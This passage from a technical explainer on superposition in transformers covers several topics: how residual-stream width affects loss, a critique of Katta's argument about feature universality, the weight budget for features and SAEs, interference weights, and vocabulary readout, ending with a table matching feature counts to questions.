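*Hierarchical Residuals* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of width. The researchers kept the layers at their usual width but grouped them into four blocks, with a wider stream running between the blocks. Learned matrices convert between the two widths. Using a 12-layer model of width 768, they compared this design with versions that had only some of the changes.

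| Version | Validation loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 3.194 |
| With the stream rescaled between blocks | 3.171 |
| With a separate stream between blocks, at the usual width | 3.157 |
| With that stream twice as wide | 3.130 |

Doubling the width accounts for 0.027 of the 0.064 total improvement, a little over 40%, and the larger conversion tables may explain part of that. When Wang and colleagues froze these tables at random values, the loss was 3.161, so the extra dimensions helped only if the model could learn to use them.

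In models with 70 million to 626 million parameters, an ordinary transformer needed about 1.30 times as much compute as the version with the doubled stream to reach the same loss. Making the stream three or four times as wide brought little further improvement beyond what the added parameters would explain.

These models therefore seem somewhat short of bandwidth, but by far less than the 100-fold ratio of neurons to dimensions. The experiment may underestimate the shortage, because each block still works at the usual width and can't read the whole wider stream at once. Depth seems to make the shortage worse. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of layers from 8 to 128 at a width of 512, the ordinary model gained less than expected from the last doubling, while models with a wider stream kept more of the expected gain.

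*The Signs Were Always There* suggests that real transformers aren't under much pressure from their limited number of dimensions. The experiments with wider streams are evidence against this, at least for models of the sizes tested.

### Two shapes with the same number of parameters

In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) argues that two common assumptions can't both be true. One is that superposition within a layer fully explains how models represent features. The other is that features are universal, meaning that two models with the same training data and equal performance learn the same features.

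The argument compares two models with the same number of parameters. Model B is twice as wide as model A but has a quarter of the layers. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a transformer's performance depends only weakly on its shape at a fixed number of parameters, so the two models should perform about equally well. If features are universal, the models also have the same features. Katta divides these equally among the layers, which gives model B four times as many features per layer and twice as many per dimension.

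Katta then uses a result from compressed sensing, that the width must be at least of order k ln(m/k). If every feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, then k = pm, and the number of features per dimension can be at most of order

m/d = 1 / (p ln(1/p)).

Katta treats this limit as the actual number. If that were right, model B, which has twice as many features per dimension as model A, would need rarer features. But how often a feature occurs depends on the text, and both models are given the same text, so one of the assumptions must be wrong.

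Dividing the network's total number of features equally among its layers gives a valid estimate of m only if each feature exists at just one layer. If features exist at more than one layer, the result can reverse. The table uses a total of 8 million features.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Layers | 80 | 20 |
| Width² × layers | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion |
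| m, if each feature exists at one layer | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Features per dimension | 25 | 50 |
| m, if each feature lasts a quarter of the depth | 2 million | 2 million |
| Features per dimension | 500 | 250 |

If features last a fixed fraction of the depth, both models have the same m, and the wider one has more room for it.

The argument also fails if the layers are wider than the minimum that compressed sensing gives. Suppose each feature exists at one layer, as Katta assumes, and is active on one token in 5,000. The loads are then 20 in model A and 80 in model B, and k ln(m/k) is about 170 and 680. Even if the bound's constant makes these values several times larger, they are still below the actual widths of 4,000 and 8,000, so the same features can fit in both models.

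Universality is also doubtful, because models that perform only about equally well may have different features. In one comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. A difference of that size is not negligible, since all the changes that Wang and colleagues made together reduced the loss by only 2%.

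Katta is right that weights and dimensions grow differently. The number of weights is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, while the total number of dimensions is proportional to the number of layers times the width. If the stock grows with the number of weights, a wider model stores more per dimension. This doesn't conflict with superposition, which concerns the features at one layer.

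### Weights for writing and reading features

The load determines most of the width a layer needs, but the total number of features has costs of its own. Some component has to write each feature and another has to read it. A direction in the stream has d entries, so writing or reading an unrelated new direction takes about d weights. Dividing the number of parameters by the width gives

70 billion / 8,192 ≈ 8.5 million

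vectors of weights. If each feature needs one vector for writing and one for reading, there are enough for about 4.3 million features in the whole network.

The same figure is a useful check on the size of an SAE. An SAE with 8.5 million latents has 70 billion weights in its decoder, as many as the whole model, and another 70 billion in its encoder. It would be surprising if the features at one layer took more information to describe than the entire network that computes them.

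But the figure isn't a strict limit on m, because features can share weights. At two bits per weight, an unrelated direction takes 16,384 bits to specify. A direction that is the sum of three others, chosen from a set of 100,000, takes only about 50 bits. The estimate of 500 million features is so much higher than 8.5 million because it allows just 12 bits per feature. That could be enough for a fact that links existing features, but not for a new, unrelated direction.

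The limit Adler and Shavit proved does allow for shared weights. It applies to any architecture and activation function, and a version of it holds even if the network makes some errors. It also covers copying N features to N outputs in any order set by the weights, a task that computes nothing new. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes, although features that follow a regular pattern may need far fewer weights.

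### Unwanted connections between features

Overlapping directions also create useless connections in the weights. A researcher can calculate how strongly a feature at one layer affects a feature at a later one by passing the first feature's direction through the weights in between and taking the dot product with the second feature's readout vector. With superposition, the result is rarely zero, even when the two features are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections interference weights.

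In one test, small networks were trained to pass 100 features, each active 2% of the time, through 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks that started from different random weights had the same useful connections, which link each feature to itself, but different unwanted ones. In a more complicated test, each output depended on several inputs, and the network had to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. Some unwanted connections were then as strong as useful ones, so ignoring weak connections isn't enough to separate the two.

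The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features, m. In 8,192 dimensions, about six in a million random directions overlap a given direction by more than 0.05, positively or negatively. A dictionary of a million features then has about 3 million pairs with an overlap this large, and a dictionary of a billion has about 3 trillion. Training can't adjust each overlap separately once m is more than twice the width, d, because there are about m²/2 pairs and the directions have only m × d entries to adjust.

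The typical noise in a reading still depends on the load, but the total number of features matters to anyone trying to understand the whole model. A dictionary of 30 million features has 900 trillion possible connections from one layer to the next, so it would be impractical to find the useful ones by removing each one and measuring the change in loss. Olah and colleagues say they already train dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worry that they will eventually need billions.

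A larger total also means more rare combinations of features that could cause errors. One hypothesis is that interference weights help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues call all their results very preliminary and aren't sure whether it is safe to ignore these weights when studying whether a model is aligned.

### Every token in the vocabulary

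To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. The number of readouts at this last step therefore always equals the vocabulary size, even when the load is low.

Pythia-70m has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and a width of 512. It computes every token's score from the same 512 numbers, so it can't set the scores independently. For example, if two tokens have similar output vectors, a change that raises one token's score will usually raise the other's too.

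This doesn't prevent the model from giving any particular token the highest score. Even two dimensions are enough if the output vectors have length one and are evenly spaced around a circle. When the final vector points exactly along one of the 50,304 output vectors, that token scores highest, but its lead over its neighbours' scores is only about eight billionths of the final vector's length. Making the token ten times as probable as its neighbours would take a final vector of length about 300 million. More dimensions allow larger leads, so the size of the vocabulary affects how wide the stream has to be for accurate predictions.

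*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) links such overlaps to how models improve with size. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/d, where d is the model's width. If the loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlaps, doubling the width halves that loss. In the open language models the paper examined, the loss did scale roughly as 1/d.

Shi and colleagues accept this as evidence of a connection but consider the mechanism unproven. Wider models usually have more parameters, which could explain the improvement. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison suggests width isn't the only cause, since a model 2.7 times as wide did about as well as a deeper one with a similar number of parameters.

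### Which count answers which question

| Question | Count to use | What else matters | A common mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many latents should an SAE have? | the layer dictionary m, at the layer it covers | how finely one separates features, how many latents are active, and which features occur in the training text | using the number of stored facts, or adding up features over layers |
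| How wide must a layer be? | the load k, and to a lesser extent the logarithm of m | the readout method and which errors are acceptable | using the stock, or counting nearly perpendicular directions |
| How much can a model know? | the stock, limited by the number of weights and the bits stored in each | how often training repeats each fact | using the width, or the number of directions that fit in it |
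| How large is the error in a typical readout? | the load divided by the width, k/d | the strengths of the active features and how their directions overlap | using m, which affects the number of false alarms but not the typical noise |
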